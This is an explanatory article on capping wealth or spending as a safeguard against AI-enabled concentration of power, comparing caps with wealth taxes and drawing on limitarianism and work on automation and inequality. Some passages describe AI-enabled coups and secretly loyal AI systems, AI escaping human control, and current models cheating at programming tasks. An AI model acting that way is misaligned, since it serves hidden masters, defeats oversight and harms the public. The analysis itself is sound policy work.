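# Caps on individual wealth or spending as a safeguard against AI-enabled power, and the case against them

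## What would be capped, and for whom

A wealth cap is a legal maximum on what one person or household may own. Some people propose such a cap, or a limit on what one person may spend, as a safeguard for when AI becomes very capable. They fear that a few owners could use AI to take political and economic power that everyone else could no longer check. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people do, because its owner would depend on far fewer willing employees and officials than rich people have until now. The limit could be set by law, or adopted as a principle for AI systems or for the long-run division of resources. A developer could write such a principle into its model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave and whom it should obey.

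The size of current fortunes has made the idea topical. Elon Musk became the first person worth more than $1 trillion on 12 June 2026, when shares in SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, began trading, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk becomes world's first trillionaire as SpaceX shares jump* (2026). His fortune has since risen and fallen across that mark with share prices, and Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026) gives Forbes's estimate for 1 December as $890 billion. The November 2026 listing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, spread large sums over more people. Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* puts each of the company's seven founders at about $24 billion after the first day's trading. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports,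 from the company's filing, that holders of Anthropic share options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September.

### Five different rules

A cap applies to net worth, which Kiplinger's *United Airlines CEO Calls for New Taxes on Wealth and Inheritances* defines as a person's assets minus their debts. Anyone whose net worth exceeds the cap surrenders the excess, so the cap is equivalent to a 100% tax on net worth above it.

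The Wealth Ceiling Project, an American campaign, wants a federal cap of $100 million per household. This is well above the $30 million it calls "enough wealth for anyone", a figure based on the cost of a very comfortable life: two good houses, cars and holidays, college for the children, and medical care in old age. Beyond that point, the campaign argues, households stop spending money on themselves and start using it to fund election campaigns, buy media and change rules so that they can accumulate more. But a list of personal expenses doesn't establish how much wealth gives a household threatening influence, so the argument supports having some ceiling better than it supports this one. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher who defends limitarianism (the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth), would set the hard cap at about $10 million. In The Nation's *The Case for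 Capping Wealth at $10 Million*, she adds a voluntary limit of $1 million for people in countries with a proper safety net.

A person with $10 billion, almost all of it in shares of one AI company that investors value at $1 trillion, owns about 1% of that company. Each share carries one vote. Under the Wealth Ceiling Project's rule, this person would give up $9.9 billion. If the remaining $100 million stayed in the company, it would carry about 0.01% of the votes. But the person may still be the chief executive, who decides a great deal even with almost no shares.

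Whether a cap reduces founders' control can depend on the company's charter as much as on the size of the cap, because votes need not be proportional to ownership. Sloan reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has an economic stake of only about 1.3%, but together they control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. They keep those votes as long as they collectively hold at least 2% of the ordinary Class A shares they owned when the company listed. If their combined fortunes of $166 billion at the first day's closing price were all in Class A shares, that 2% would be worth about $3.3 billion, or roughly $475 million each. On that estimate, a cap of $100 million per founder would end the arrangement, while a cap of $1 billion would let them keep control with well under 1% of the company's shares.

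A wealth tax takes a share of what a person owns but sets no maximum on wealth. Several have been proposed in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren's bill would charge households and trusts 2% a year on net worth above $50 million and a further 1% above $1 billion, according to her Senate office. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna propose an annual 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, Fortune (2026) reports. The research centre Equitable Growth describes a plan called Five & Dime, with higher rates of 5% above $50 million and 10% above $250 million. California's Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, was a one-time tax of up to 5% on the state's billionaires.

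The table applies the three annual taxes and the $100 million cap to the person with $10 billion. The middle column shows the bill on today's fortune. The last two columns assume that the shares rise 10% a year, that the tax is due at the end of each year on wealth above each threshold, and that the person sells shares to pay it. The table leaves out other taxes.

| Rule | Due on $10 billion | Fortune after ten years | Part of original shares still held |
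|---|---|---|---|
| No wealth tax | nothing | $25.9 billion | 100% |
| Warren bill | $289 million | $19.3 billion | 74% |
| Sanders–Khanna bill | $450 million | $16.1 billion | 62% |
| Five & Dime | $985 million | $9.2 billion | 35% |
| $100 million cap | $9.9 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.4% |

Under the Warren and Sanders–Khanna bills, a person's fortune keeps growing while their control of the company shrinks. For someone worried about voting control, the table's last column matters more than the one before it, and a tax reduces that control more than its critics on the left sometimes acknowledge. But it works slowly, and AI fortunes have been growing faster than 10% a year. Musk's rose from $461.7 billion to $902 billion in the twelve months to 3 December 2026, according to Bloomberg's index as relayed by the Russian state agency TASS in *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of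 world's next three* (2026). No annual tax rate in the table comes close to offsetting that growth.

An extreme wealth line is a measure, not a cap. It marks the level above which researchers judge that the harms of concentrated wealth are no longer acceptable. Burchardt, Robeyns and colleagues (2025), at the London School of Economics and its partner organisations, wrote *Let's be clear* to correct people who had mistaken the line for a cap, including participants in a discussion at the 2025 annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. They compare it to the poverty line, which implies that someone should do something about poverty but leaves open whether the remedy is cash, jobs or schooling. The extreme wealth line has no agreed figure yet because researchers are still studying where the harms begin or accelerate. A person with $10 billion would presumably be far above it, but the line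 itself would not require them to give up any of their wealth.

The distinction is sound but easy to miss, because Robeyns co-wrote the article and also wants a hard cap of $10 million. The Good Lobby (2026), a European campaign group, likewise supports both the line and a Wealth Cap Declaration that calls for a ceiling on what any one person in Europe can hold. Burchardt and colleagues also separate policies that would rule out extreme wealth from policies that make it less likely. The first group includes a 100% marginal tax rate and a lifetime limit on the gifts and inheritances one person may receive. The second includes antitrust law, stronger unions and action against tax havens. The lifetime limit would not affect a founder who inherited nothing until the founder tried to pass on the $10 billion, which may be decades too late if the concern is who controls AI while it is being developed.

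A spending cap limits how much one person may spend in a given period, either in total or for a single purpose such as elections or computing power. A person with $10 billion would keep the whole fortune, including the votes attached to their shares. If election spending were limited to $10 million a year, they could not personally finance a national campaign, but they could still run their company and decide whom its AI serves. A cap on total spending is harder to define because it must specify whether buying an asset counts as spending. If it does not count, the same person could sell some shares and buy a newspaper.

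A return cap limits how much an investor may get back from a company to a multiple of the sum invested. OpenAI once set such a limit for its investors. Under a cap of 100 times, a person whose $10 billion fortune came from a $50 million investment could keep $5 billion and would forgo the rest. If they had invested $100 million, they would keep everything. The rule ignores how rich the investor is, and it is awkward to apply to founders and staff, who mostly invest work. Khaleej Times gives an average purchase price of $2.91 a share for the Anthropic options outstanding in September and 52 cents for those granted through 2023. The first-day closing price of $97.17 was about 33 and 187 times those prices, so a cap of 100 times would reduce the gain on a typical early grant but not on the average one. In either case, holders would keep their votes unless the company's charter also removed them.

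### Whose wealth, by what yardstick, and where the excess goes

The Wealth Ceiling Project would limit households, while the European declaration would limit persons. With a cap of $100 million, a couple could hold $200 million if the cap applied to each person, but only $100 million if it applied to the household. A personal cap also leaves more room for families that act together. Nairametrics lists Rob Walton as the ninth-richest person in the world with $152 billion, but control of Walmart depends on the nearly 45% that the Walton family holds collectively. Warren's bill counts trusts alongside households, which removes one obvious way to divide a fortune on paper.

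None of these proposals would limit companies or states. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in its public offering and a concurrent private placement, and a strict cap on every founder and employee would leave that money under the control of whoever runs the company. In most versions, states would receive what the cap takes. A cap on individuals is at best a partial answer to power concentration, where a few people can decide for everyone else and cannot be held to account, because those people may hold their power through an office rather than their own wealth.

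Another choice is between a fixed sum and a multiple of what ordinary people have. Social Europe describes a model for Europe with an effective cap at 1,000 times average net wealth. The American equivalent would be roughly $1.4 billion. According to Federal Reserve figures in Herbst's *Fourteen to One* (2026), the top 1% of households held $60.3 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, or 32.5% of the total, which implies about $186 trillion in all and some $1.4 million per household. The person with $10 billion would keep 14% of their fortune under this rule and 1% under the Wealth Ceiling Project's. A cap of 1,000 times the median, the wealth of the household in the middle, would be much lower because the largest fortunes raise the average but not the median.

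AI makes that technical difference matter more. Many economists and AI researchers expect advanced AI to raise the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. If they are right, average wealth could climb along with the top fortunes and raise any ceiling tied to it. The median might barely move, so a ceiling tied to the median would still hold the richest to a fixed multiple of the middle household's wealth. A cap set at a fixed sum would reach more people as the economy grew. If AI made the economy ten times richer, a $100 million fortune would be far less exceptional than it is today, and the cap would affect people whom nobody had considered a danger. A $100 million cap would already reach beyond billionaires. The share marketplace Hill estimated before the listing that 598 Anthropic employees, excluding the founders, would each hold at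 least $100 million in equity, though Khaleej Times notes that Reuters could not verify the estimate.

Someone also has to receive the $9.9 billion. If the holder must sell shares and pay the treasury in cash, the votes go to the buyers, who will often be investment funds. If the government takes the shares instead, it becomes a shareholder in an AI company, and a large one once it has done the same to every big holder. If the company cancels the shares, everyone else's portion grows, including that of whoever already has control. A gift to a foundation that the donor directs would satisfy many definitions of a cap but change little about who decides. Campaigners tend to treat the excess as revenue. The Good Lobby, for example, would spend it on public services and a just green transition. Social Europe estimates that the 1,000-times cap would raise €1,281 billion in its first year, or 10.8%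 of GDP, compared with €357 billion from the steepest ordinary wealth tax it considers. The yield from the cap then settles at a lower level, as one would expect of a tax that removes most of its own base.

### What people concerned about AI propose instead

Few writers on AI propose a strict personal cap. Most nearby proposals tax large fortunes, dilute them or share out what AI produces. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* collects several from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth, arguing that they will otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob". OpenAI has proposed taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, and a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the gains without capping individual gains. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, favours "universal basic compute",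 which would give each person access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment. Musk wants the federal government to send cheques large enough to count as a high income.

Altman's and Musk's ideas could leave a person with $10 billion as rich as before. A cap would also reduce both men's own fortunes, so its absence from their proposals is weak evidence about its merits. An opinion piece in The New Republic (2026) comes closer to the reasoning behind a cap. It links Musk's trillion and the coming AI listings to the political power of the very rich, and rejects the usual aim of making them pay a "fair share" towards some revenue target. It argues instead that taxes on their wealth, incomes and estates should be heavy enough to reduce that power, though it does not name a maximum sum per person.

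Voluntary giving does not cap wealth either. All seven Anthropic founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity in the company to philanthropy, but Sloan notes that the prospectus describes the pledges as revocable and not legally binding. If the founders fulfill them, each will still have about $4.8 billion at the first day's share price, which is 48 times the Wealth Ceiling Project's limit for a household.

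## How advanced AI could turn money into power

Someone with $10 billion can buy a great deal of influence today, but almost all of it depends on other people's cooperation. A newspaper owner needs reporters willing to write what the owner wants. A company that breaks the law needs lawyers, accountants and engineers who keep quiet, and a president who refuses to leave office needs officials and soldiers who obey. Any of these people can refuse, resign, strike or leak, and all of them can vote. They often go along anyway, but a rich person or a ruler can't be sure they will, and this limits what either will attempt.

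People who want to cap wealth because of AI believe that this limit could disappear. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of employees, officials and soldiers, and costs less than they do.
2. It does what its owner wants, without the scruples or divided loyalties of a human workforce.
3. More money buys more of this labour, because the number of AI workers someone can run depends on how much computing power they can pay for.
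4. Courts and police go on protecting large fortunes, while people who have lost their jobs also lose their means of pushing back.

If AI did whatever its owner wanted, money would turn into power far more directly than it does now. That obedience is not certain, since developers already train their systems to refuse some requests. An AI soldier that would not fire on protesters would preserve the check that human soldiers provide when they refuse such an order. Much would depend on whether the owner could remove that refusal, which has more to do with who controls the AI than with who is rich.

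Rudolf Laine, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that capital, which includes factories, data centres and software as well as money, will matter more after AGI than before it. Today, he points out, exceptional work is surprisingly hard to buy. A rich buyer often can't tell who is good, the best people are scarce, and many of them care more about their own project than about the buyer's. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had billions to spend on it, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead. Readers disputed Laine's claim that SpaceX was the poorer company, but the example works as long as Bezos could afford whatever talent was for sale. An AI researcher would be much easier to buy. Once one copy had proved itself, anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand more, and none of them would insist on pursuing its own project.

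Outsiders would lose their usual route to influence. Founders, scientists and intellectuals have often started with little money and become influential, but an investor who can pay for hundreds of AI-run start-ups doesn't need a human founder. Governments would also need their citizens less. Laine thinks states have treated people well in recent centuries partly because a free, educated and prosperous population made a state rich and strong. If AI ran the economy and the army, goodwill would be a state's only reason to look after its people.

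Laine has since stressed that this weaker position of people in general was his main point, and that many readers had focused on inequality between people instead. This limits how far his argument supports a wealth cap, which would narrow the gap between the richest person and everyone else but would not make a government need its citizens again. If the government collected the excess wealth as shares in AI companies, it could end up depending on its citizens even less.

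### What full automation would change

The most discussed economic version of the argument is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The paper starts from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

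Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Machines have needed people to work with them, so each additional machine has added less than the last unless the number of workers also grew. When the rich accumulated capital, returns on it fell and wages rose, which limited this source of inequality. The evidence mostly supports them. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that capital is not a good substitute for labour, at least in the American economy.

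Under full automation this correction would stop. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still have jobs, perhaps even at high wages, but production would not depend on their work. If some important tasks still required a person, labour's share of income could instead rise, because machines would make everything else cheap and people would spend more of their income on the remaining human work. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do those last tasks.

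The essay does not predict when that will happen, but in a footnote it cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when machines could do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. The survey predates most of the AI systems that now prompt proposals to cap wealth.

Once capital earns nearly all income, the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of ownership, which is far more unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own home, and a cheap house is of little use for building or running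 robots. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) challenges both the claim that labour's share of income will go to zero and the claim that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. His objection to the first claim matters less for political power than for income. A ruler who wants to stop depending on soldiers only has to replace the soldiers, so the danger could arrive once AI can do a limited number of critical jobs in the army, the civil service and the AI companies, long before it can do everyone's. People could also keep earning good wages in an economy that they could no longer halt by striking.

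### Frozen and growing inequality

According to Trammell and Patel, inequality under full automation would settle at a high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Each family would keep roughly the share of total wealth it had when full automation arrived, which would be enough to create the static society Laine fears. But Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing, because the rich will probably continue to save at higher rates and earn higher returns.

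The two cases are easy to compare. Suppose a group starts with a share s0 of all wealth, and its wealth grows faster than everyone else's by a gap of d a year. After t years, its share is:

s(t) = s0·e^(dt) / (1 − s0 + s0·e^(dt))

The factor e^(dt) is how much the group's wealth has grown relative to everyone else's, and dividing by the new total gives the group's new share. The table applies the formula to a group that starts with 1% of all wealth.

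| Annual gap in growth | Share after 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years | Years until the group owns half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | never |
| 2 points | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 230 |
| 5 points | 1.6% | 4.3% | 11% | 92 |
| 10 points | 2.7% | 17% | 60% | 46 |
| 20 points | 7% | 80% | over 99% | 23 |

The starting share also matters. The richest 1% of American households hold 32.5% of household wealth, so they would hold 47% in 30 years if their wealth grew just two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Musk's fortune of $890 billion is about 0.5% of American household wealth. Even if it grew ten points a year faster than everyone else's, he or his heirs would own only about 9% after 30 years. Compound growth could therefore give a million or so rich households most of the country's wealth fairly soon, but it would take far longer to give one person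 a dominant share. A million households are too many to be called a few people deciding for everyone else, unless a small number of them control the companies the rest have invested in.

Musk's fortune recently grew faster than any rate in the table, but mostly because share prices jumped, so projecting that growth over 30 years would be a mistake.

Trammell and Patel have a better reason to expect a lasting gap, which is that some of the fastest-growing companies are private and take money only from large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% at the time of the essay. One of the essay's examples was xAI, in which the sultan of Oman could invest directly but an American with an ordinary pension account could not. Within a year, Anthropic had listed on the stock market, and so had SpaceX, which by then included xAI. That weakens the example,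 though early backers had already collected some of the steepest gains. Trammell and Patel also accept that AI could narrow the gap by making companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool. But they see one change that could counteract this. Heirs have often shrunk family fortunes by spending them, and better ways to restrict that spending could prevent this.

An annual wealth tax reduces the gap by roughly its own rate. If most of a fortune lies above the tax threshold, the 5% tax that Sanders and Khanna propose would cut a ten-point gap to about five points, and a 1% share would grow to about 4% after 30 years instead of 17%. A tax equal to the gap would keep inequality constant, and only a higher one would reduce it. A cap at a fixed sum is more drastic, because someone at the limit cannot get richer and their share shrinks as the rest of the economy grows. If lawmakers set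 the cap as a multiple of average wealth, the largest permitted share would stay about the same as long as the population did not change much.

### Taxing capital while voters still can

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. They do not propose a cap on fortunes. They admit that the tax would lower the growth rate, because it would discourage saving in an economy that grows by accumulating machines. They would accept slower growth because they want to spread ownership as well as income. In their simplest model, a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would cause no inefficiency, but a few people could still end up owning all the capital.

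Some economists think ownership is the wrong thing to worry about. Tom Holden, for example, argued that only unequal consumption matters, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*. That view is reasonable if the aim is to give everyone a good standard of living, but less persuasive if the aim is to limit power, because someone who holds $10 billion in shares and never spends it can still vote those shares.

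Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. People tend to care less about the money they leave behind than the money they will spend, so such a tax should reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. Mowshowitz objects that in a world this advanced the very rich may not die, and even if they do, the tax may come decades too late.

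Trammell and Patel also consider requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, much as American law generally requires charitable foundations to spend 5% of their assets. The aim would be to stop the fortunes of the keenest savers from outgrowing everyone else's. If the government confiscated whatever people failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above some level. A cap on total spending would have the opposite effect, because it would make the rich save more and their wealth grow even faster relative to everyone else's. A cap aimed at one purpose, such as elections, would have less of this effect, although some of the money would still go into savings.

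Trammell and Patel also consider a permanent ceiling on the ratio between the highest income and the median, which would stop the richest from pulling away indefinitely. They point out that if incomes were capped this way and work were no longer needed, the families with the most children could come to predominate.

Investors could avoid any of these taxes by moving their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might when robots build robots, this takes at most a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers. A country that attracted enough of them might become too powerful for others to punish for undercutting their taxes. Trammell discusses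 whether autocracies could outgrow democracies in this way in a later interview, Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics within a country. They argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to make them work hard, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They don't think democracy must collapse when workers lose their economic importance, because people can also get power from their ability to cause damage, and technology may spread that ability widely even while it makes labour unnecessary.

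Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who has written about how people could gradually lose control to AI, argued in a comment under the essay that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. He added that if the public's capacity for violence did give it leverage, governments would have a strong reason to take that capacity away. This objection is serious because a democracy that survives only because its citizens could cause a catastrophe doesn't seem stable. Trammell and Patel also don't explain how people could have enough of this power to be heard but not enough to endanger everyone.

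Mowshowitz expects that if voters kept control while inequality became extreme, they would tax or confiscate the largest fortunes anyway. If they lost control, whoever had taken it would decide, and a wealth cap would have little effect. On this view, a cap would be easiest to pass when it was least needed. Supporters could answer that this is a reason to pass one early, before AI can replace soldiers and officials. But an early cap would apply while the economy still depends on human founders and investors, when Trammell and Patel's point that hard work would no longer need to be rewarded doesn't yet hold. Mowshowitz considers wealth taxes today highly destructive.

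### Faster routes to power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, has examined how a small group could take control of a country much sooner than it could by waiting for its wealth to compound. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Wiblin (2025) interviews one of Forethought's researchers, who describes three main routes. Personal wealth plays a different part in each.

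In a military coup, someone turns the AI systems of the existing armed forces against the government. This requires authority over those systems or a way to tamper with them, so a general or an engineer at a defence contractor may be better placed to do this than a billionaire. In what Davidson calls autocratisation, elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their own power. Rich donors may have helped them win office, but once elected, the leaders can use the state's resources instead of a private fortune.

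Money matters most when a private group builds its own AI-controlled armed force. An individual could in principle pay for a very large project. Musk's fortune, for example, is about eight times the $107.3 billion Anthropic raised when it listed, although selling that many shares would drive down their price. A cap of $100 million would prevent one person from paying for such a force alone, but it would not stop a company from building one with its investors' money.

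Davidson also warns about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. A government could then deploy the system in its ministries or army without knowing whose orders it would follow in a crisis. Planting a secret loyalty requires access to the training process and a way to hide it. A founder with a majority of the company's votes might manage this, and so might a few trusted employees with modest savings.

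A wealth cap is therefore a weaker safeguard against sudden seizures of power than its supporters might hope. In most of Davidson's scenarios, control of a company or a government matters more than personal wealth, and a cap would help mainly where it forced a founder to give up shareholder votes. It could do more against gradual change. Researchers at Forethought also worry that AI could slowly widen inequality and make it harder for the public to understand what is going on. The owner of a large fortune can build influence over time by paying for media and lobbying year after year.

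### Whether people would still own anything

All of these arguments assume that people will own the machines. Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he lists several premises that they leave mostly unstated and finds the combination absurd. These premises include that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible investment decisions when AI far outthinks them, and that someone enforces property rights however large the fortunes become.

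His main objection is that the best returns would go to AI systems that someone has told, directly or indirectly, to seek them. AI systems would end up with nearly all property if the law let them own it, and would have trouble doing business at all if it did not. Kulveit similarly expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because rapid change would create new kinds of capital that AI systems would understand first, and human investors could not simply buy a slice of everything.

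If an AI system invested on behalf of a family trust, the family would still own everything on paper but would have little idea what the system was doing, much as small shareholders know little about the companies they own. If the AI system owned assets itself, a wealth cap that applied only to people would not reach them, and anyone near the cap would have a reason to put assets in an AI's name. The law would have to count those assets as the person's or cap the AI as well.

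Mowshowitz also does not mind inequality in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies. But he thinks there is a good counterargument, that enough wealth soon becomes power. So although he rejects most of Trammell and Patel's scenario, he accepts the link between wealth and power, which is what matters most to supporters of a cap.

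Simon Lermen mocks the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies. Property rights, he argues, last only as long as someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs were rich, but the better-armed Spanish took their gold, and an AI far more powerful than any government would have no more reason to respect human property than the Spanish had to respect the Aztecs'. If there were many such AIs, they might respect one another's property but not people's. Lermen adds that even an AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a response to Trammell and Patel, Ben Thompson also doubts that today's property law would survive. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he finds it more realistic that AI this capable would escape human control altogether.

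The usual reply is that the change may be less abrupt. If developers succeed in making advanced AI behave like a good employee, it will serve its users and obey the law, including property law. The companies and officials in charge would have their own fortunes to protect and little time to design a new economic system. This is plausible only if developers succeed, and Lermen doubts they will. A commenter on his essay pointed out that current systems sometimes cheat at programming tasks, even though their developers don't want them to.

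If Lermen is right, a wealth cap would not help, because neither the fortunes nor the law limiting them would mean anything. But money could still be turned into power if property rights lasted long enough for a rich person to buy computing power, a controlling stake or an armed force. A person who had done that would no longer need the courts to protect their wealth. The period in which a cap could matter may therefore be short, and would come before the distant future in which anyone could own a galaxy.

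### Whether AI would make its owners rich

People who worry about AI fortunes often assume that a few companies will dominate the market and keep most of the gains. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, says there is reason to expect this because AI developers have large economies of scale and scope, meaning that their average costs fall as they grow and as they offer more products. He warns that the resulting concentration could lead to an "unprecedented accumulation of power".

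Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that analyses like his are out of date. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. AI resembles a railway in that training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap. But rivals can soon offer a model nearly as good for far less. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months.

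They also doubt that the company with the most users will pull ahead, which could happen if AI improved mainly by learning from users' conversations. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and for that they need good practice problems. Prices have fallen, as expected in a competitive market. OpenAI launched its o3 model in April 2025 at $10 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and that August it priced the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25.

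Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which the world economy grows 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition leaves them a profit margin of 1%, about the same as a grocery chain's. Each therefore makes $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of world output than Google's profits today. Most of the gains go to everyone else, and wealth inequality may even fall. They call this one plausible outcome among many.

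Their scenario would disappoint investors more than founders. Going by the founders' stakes, Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading. Profits of $100 billion a year that arrived only in 2045 would be a poor return on that price. But founders who sold earlier would keep the money and the buyers would bear the loss, so a few people could become extremely rich even if the profits never arrived.

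The gains from AI could also go to the suppliers AI developers depend on. Goldstein and Salib leave the markets for chips and data centres out of their main analysis, but they accept that these look much more concentrated than the market for AI models. A company that dominated one of them might capture the gains that AI developers lost by competing with each other. Trammell and Patel say in a footnote that the owners of whatever a new technology depends on have usually earned more from it than its inventors. Neither possibility would necessarily stop capital as a whole from taking a larger share of income.

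Buyers of AI matter as much as sellers in turning money into power. Competition among developers would stop any one of them from overcharging, but it would also make AI labour cheap for anyone who wanted thousands of loyal workers. Someone with $10 billion could buy 1,000 times as much AI labour as someone with $10 million. The richer buyer's AI might not be much better, since a model's ability rises slowly with the computing power used to train it, and a rival could have something similar within months. But a lead of a few months could be enough to succeed in a coup or a cyberattack, and in slower contests the richer side could still run far more copies.

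## The argument that nobody should be so rich

Philosophers argued for limits on wealth long before anyone worried about AI fortunes. In *The Laws*, Plato proposed that no citizen should own more than four times the poverty limit, because he expected a city with both very rich and very poor people to end in civil war. Sophie de Grouchy, writing in France in 1798, warned that excessively rich citizens could endanger the legal and political order, as Robeyns (2019) recounts in *The most blasphemous idea in contemporary discourse?*

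The view got its modern name, limitarianism, from a 2017 paper by Robeyns. *Having Too Much* (Robeyns 2023) reprints it alongside work by critics and supporters. The paper makes two arguments, one about political equality and one about people in need. They support different limits, and AI would affect each argument differently.

### Political equality and unmet needs

The democratic argument runs roughly as follows:

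1. Citizens of a democracy should have equal political influence.
2. People with more money than they need to flourish can spend the rest on politics at almost no cost to themselves, which gives them more influence than other citizens.
3. Laws on campaigns, lobbying and the media can reduce this extra influence but can't remove it.
4. Nobody should therefore have more money than they need to flourish.

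For the second premise, Robeyns relies on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who describes four ways of turning money into influence. Rich people can fund politicians, who then owe them favours. They can decide who gets to run, because a candidate who can't raise money rarely reaches the ballot. They can buy media outlets and pay for lobbyists and think tanks. If they own firms, they can threaten to move production abroad when a government plans a rule they dislike. A very rich person can give $100 to a campaign without giving up anything that matters to their life, while a poor person who gives the same amount may have to go without food or heating.

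A reader of Robeyns's 2019 article objected that rich people disagree with one another, so their efforts partly cancel out. The objection is reasonable when applied to funding rival candidates, but weaker when applied to control over who runs. If no rich donor supports a proposal, voters may never get the chance to choose it, however much the donors disagree on other issues.

The argument from unmet needs has a different starting point:

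1. Many people have urgent needs that governments could meet if they had more money.
2. Money above a certain line does nothing to help its owner flourish.
3. It is wrong to keep money that does nothing for you when it could meet someone's urgent needs.
4. Money above the line should therefore go towards those needs.

Robeyns accepts that this argument works only if there is extreme poverty, serious disadvantage such as homelessness or untreated mental illness, or a large shared problem such as climate change, and only if government money can help. She thinks all of these conditions hold today.

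The third premise is a milder version of Peter Singer's principle that people should prevent suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice. Robeyns's argument concerns only money above the line, whereas many readers take Singer to rule out piano lessons and foreign holidays as long as anyone is starving. Her argument also applies whether someone earned a fortune, inherited it or stole it.

Rich people might reply that they still want the money. Robeyns doesn't think this matters, because she defines flourishing by objective things such as health, housing and education, not by whether people get what they want. Anyone who thinks people's own wishes determine what is good for them will reject the second premise.

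### Where the line falls

Robeyns calls her line the riches line and treats it as the mirror image of a poverty line. Citizens would discuss what a person needs for a fully flourishing life in their own time and place. In Europe today, she suggests, this might include a decent car, or public transport that reaches a few hundred miles, but not a private jet. The cost of everything on the list gives an annual sum, for which she uses €200,000 as an illustration. To decide whether someone is above it, she calculates what she calls the power of material resources:

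PMR = (YG + YK + A − EXP − T − G) × ES × CF

YG is a household's gross income and YK is its income in kind. A is what the household's assets would pay each year if the owner exchanged them for an annuity, a regular payment for life. The formula then subtracts the costs of earning an income (EXP), taxes (T), and gifts that add to someone else's resources (G). Donations to political campaigns don't count as gifts, so billionaires couldn't get below the line by financing a candidate. ES adjusts for the size of the household, and CF for disabilities and other circumstances that reduce what a household can do with its money.

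For example, a single person with 40 years to live might have €8 million in assets and €60,000 a year left from a salary after taxes and costs. Ignoring interest, the assets would provide €200,000 a year, for a total of €260,000, which is above the illustrative line. For a couple with two young children and the same money, the total would be divided by two under the European scale that Robeyns cites, giving €130,000, well below the line.

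Robeyns originally used this line for both arguments. She now agrees with critics that the democratic argument needs a relative limit, because political influence depends on how much more someone has than everyone else. A person with €8 million would have little advantage in a country where most people had €6 million, but could dominate one where most people had almost nothing.

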